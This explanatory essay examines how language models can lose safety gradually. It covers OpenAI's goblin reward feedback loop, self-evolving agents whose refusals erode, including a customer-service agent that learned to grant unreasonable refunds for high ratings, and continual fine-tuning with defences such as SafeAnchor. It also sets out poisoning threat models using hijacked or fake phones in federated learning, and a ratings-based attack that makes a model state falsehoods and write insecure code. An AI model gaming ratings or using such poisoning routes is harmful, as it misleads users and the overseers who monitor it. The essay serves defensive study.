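OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175% more often than before, and "gremlin" 52% more often. OpenAI was not alarmed at the time. It had counted these words only because a safety researcher who had come across a few of them asked to include them in a check of the model's verbal habits.

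The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. It found that most mentions of goblins came from a setting called "Nerdy", which gave ChatGPT a playful personality. Nerdy answers were 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions, so the average Nerdy answer had about 78 times as many as the average answer without the setting. A reward meant to encourage the personality also favoured creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem.

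The habit also spread to answers given without the Nerdy instructions, where mentions of the creatures rose during training by nearly the same proportion as in Nerdy answers. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward made creature words more common, some of the model's answers became training examples, and training on those examples made the words more common still. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the data used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, along with other recurring creatures, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

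OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy setting. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress these mentions.

The cause was OpenAI's own reward, not an attack, but the case shows that a small, steady preference can build up over several releases without setting off an alarm. It also shows that a model's answers can carry a habit into its successor's training data, where checks on parameters would miss it. An operator who returns to clean parameters but keeps the data may therefore see the habit come back.

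### Safety during repeated training

OpenAI could only reconstruct what had happened after the fact, but controlled studies can measure a model's safety as it trains. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied AI agents that improve themselves by retraining on data they have generated, storing memories of past tasks, or changing their tools and working methods. In one experiment, two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model repeatedly invented coding problems and trained on solving them. The researchers trained the models for 200 steps and tested them on a set of harmful requests every ten steps. The share of safe answers declined throughout, an erosion that Shao and colleagues describe as gradual but persistent.

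Self-training made models less safe without an attacker, even when the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly unsafe. Extra safety training repaired only part of the damage. It raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the level before self-training. An agent that operates a computer had also refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites, but it no longer did either after it trained itself on increasingly difficult tasks.

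Memory can have a similar effect without any change to the parameters. Shao and colleagues gave a 480-billion-parameter coding model three rounds of practice, after which it could consult its own notes on what had worked. Its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the model to treat its notes only as references raised the rate to 66.9%.

Some of the changes were sudden. In another experiment, a simulated customer-service agent handled 100 rounds of requests, and Shao and colleagues tested it every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it became much worse. Some time in the previous ten rounds, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it associated refunds with good ratings. Each test had only ten questions, so the timing of the change is clearer than its size. Monitoring for slow trends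 would have found nothing before round 60.

Ordinary fine-tuning on a series of subjects can also erode safety. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on medical questions, then legal tasks, then programming, with 5,000 examples of each. The model's safety score, which combined tests of refusal, truthfulness and bias, fell from 91.4 to 43.6 after all three subjects. A Mistral model's score fell from 88.7 to 39.2. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) argues that such losses are a structural property of fine-tuning and do not depend on malicious data.

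The next table compares several defences on the Llama model. The last column is the average score on the three subjects.

| Method | Safety score | Subject score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Fine-tuning with no protection | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| EWC, which holds important parameters in place | 52.1 | 59.4 |
| Mixing 10% safety examples into the data | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |

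SafeAnchor uses 500 examples to estimate which directions in the parameters matter most for safe behaviour, and it removes most or all of each update's movement in those directions. It also penalises changes in the model's answers on these examples, compared with the version from before training on the current subject. Because this reference moves with each subject, the penalty alone would let small changes add up. After each subject, SafeAnchor therefore measures how many of 200 harmful requests the model refuses and compares the refusal rate with the original model's. If the rate has fallen by more than 5%, the model gets extra safety training, which happened three times in 15 rounds of fine-tuning.

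Both studies used small models or short runs, and neither shows how much safety declines in a commercial system whose operator tests for it. They do suggest that a deployed model's safety may decline without an attacker, so an operator who detects a decline can't assume that someone caused it deliberately. A deliberate push could also be mistaken for an ordinary side effect of training.

### How many contributors could be malicious

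In most of the simulated attacks, between 10% and 50% of contributors were malicious. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that this is unrealistic for large federated systems. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which runs such a system for its phone keyboard. The paper puts the keyboard's installations at about a billion, so an attacker would need to control 250 million phones to reach 25%.

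Shejwalkar and colleagues describe three ways an attacker could gain full control of many phones, which would let it send any update. It could buy phones for about $25 each, pay for access to phones that someone else has already hijacked, or hijack new ones through a popular app. It would then have to avoid security software and keep up with changes to the app that does the training. At $25 each, 25% of a billion phones would cost over $6 billion, and 0.01%, or 100,000 phones, would cost $2.5 million. The researchers take 0.01% as the realistic upper limit for attackers with full control. They put the limit at 0.1% for attackers who can only corrupt the data on a phone, which is easier.

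They then tested attacks meant to reduce accuracy on three datasets, with at least 1,000 simulated contributors. When 1% of contributors were malicious, attacks on servers that used existing defences reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. Norm clipping, one of the simplest defences, worked as well as far more complicated ones. Limiting how much data each contributor could use was also very effective against corrupted data. They argue that contracts and professionally maintained software make malicious updates unlikely in federations of banks or hospitals.

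The arithmetic of cumulative drift supports the view that the number of malicious contributors matters. Suppose the server clips updates to length 1, the learning rate is 1, and 0.01% of contributors push steadily in one direction. They can move the model by 0.0001 per round. Over 3,000 rounds, the length of Google's keyboard training, this adds up to 0.3 even if honest updates do nothing to counter it. If 10% of contributors were malicious, the total would be 300. With 6,500 phones in each round and honest updates whose random part has length 1, the 0.01% would need about 15,000 rounds to move the model as far as the accumulated noise does.

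Shejwalkar and colleagues' results are less reassuring for a server without defences. Malicious updates from 0.01% of contributors reduced accuracy on handwritten characters from 83.4% to 73.4% under plain averaging, the only rule that federated applications used in practice at the time. They call plain averaging highly robust because the models still learned. But they write that a fall from 85% to around 80% would matter to a real service, and that its operator might never notice because they would have no way of knowing that 85% was possible.

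The case also has two gaps. Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test backdoors, which can do harm while accuracy stays normal, and they assume that the operator can keep out fake participants. They say that if an attacker could run millions of fake accounts, the operator should improve its identity checks before using federated learning.

Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, dispute that second assumption. They argue that a fake phone costs far less than a hijacked one, because free software can imitate many phones on a single computer. The attacker also fully controls a fake phone and has no security software to evade. A fake phone holds no genuine user's data, but MPAF does not need any because it pushes towards a fixed random model. On a dataset of shopping records, fake contributors amounting to 10% reduced accuracy by 32% under the trimmed mean. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) also treats fake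 contributors as a realistic threat, as do Xie and colleagues, whose PoisonedFL attack depends on them.

Whether an attack is practical depends on how many fake phones it needs as well as the price of each one. To add fakes equal to 10% of a billion phones, an attacker would need 100 million of them. Even if one computer could imitate 100 phones, that would take a million computers, and the operator could still require proof that each participant is a real device. A service with 10,000 users is much more exposed, because the same share would take only 1,000 fakes, which ten such computers could run. Both sides based their conclusions on simulations, so neither has shown how many fake participants could join a large system in use.

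### Poisoning through ratings

The figures for phones do not apply directly to a language model that learns from its users' ratings. An attacker there needs accounts instead of devices, and the important figure is the attacker's share of the ratings. OpenAI said in 2025 that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so 50,000 fake accounts would be only 0.01% of that number. But if 1% of genuine users rated answers, every fake account did, and each rater gave the same number of ratings, the attacker would supply about 1% of the ratings.

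*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack by an ordinary user who could write prompts and rate the model's answers but could not edit the answers or the training data. After training on the ratings, a 7-billion-parameter model stated false facts and wrote insecure code, including on prompts unlike the attacker's. Its general abilities hardly changed, so a standard benchmark would not have revealed the attack.

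A few hundred malicious interactions were enough for the attack to work, but in one of the main experiments they made up a tenth of a training set of 2,000 examples. In a large service, one person's ratings would be a tiny fraction of the data. Hillel and colleagues cite research suggesting that a small share may offer less protection than it seems to, because the success of poisoning depends more on the number of malicious examples than on their share. They did not test their own attack at the scale of a commercial service or over a long series of updates. They describe deliberate manipulation of feedback as under-explored.

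None of these company accounts or research papers documents a deliberate slow poisoning of a deployed language model, but this is only weak evidence that it has never happened. OpenAI needed several months to trace the cause of the goblin mentions, even though the word is easy to search for, and an attacker would choose a change that is harder to find. A company that discovered such an attack might not disclose it.
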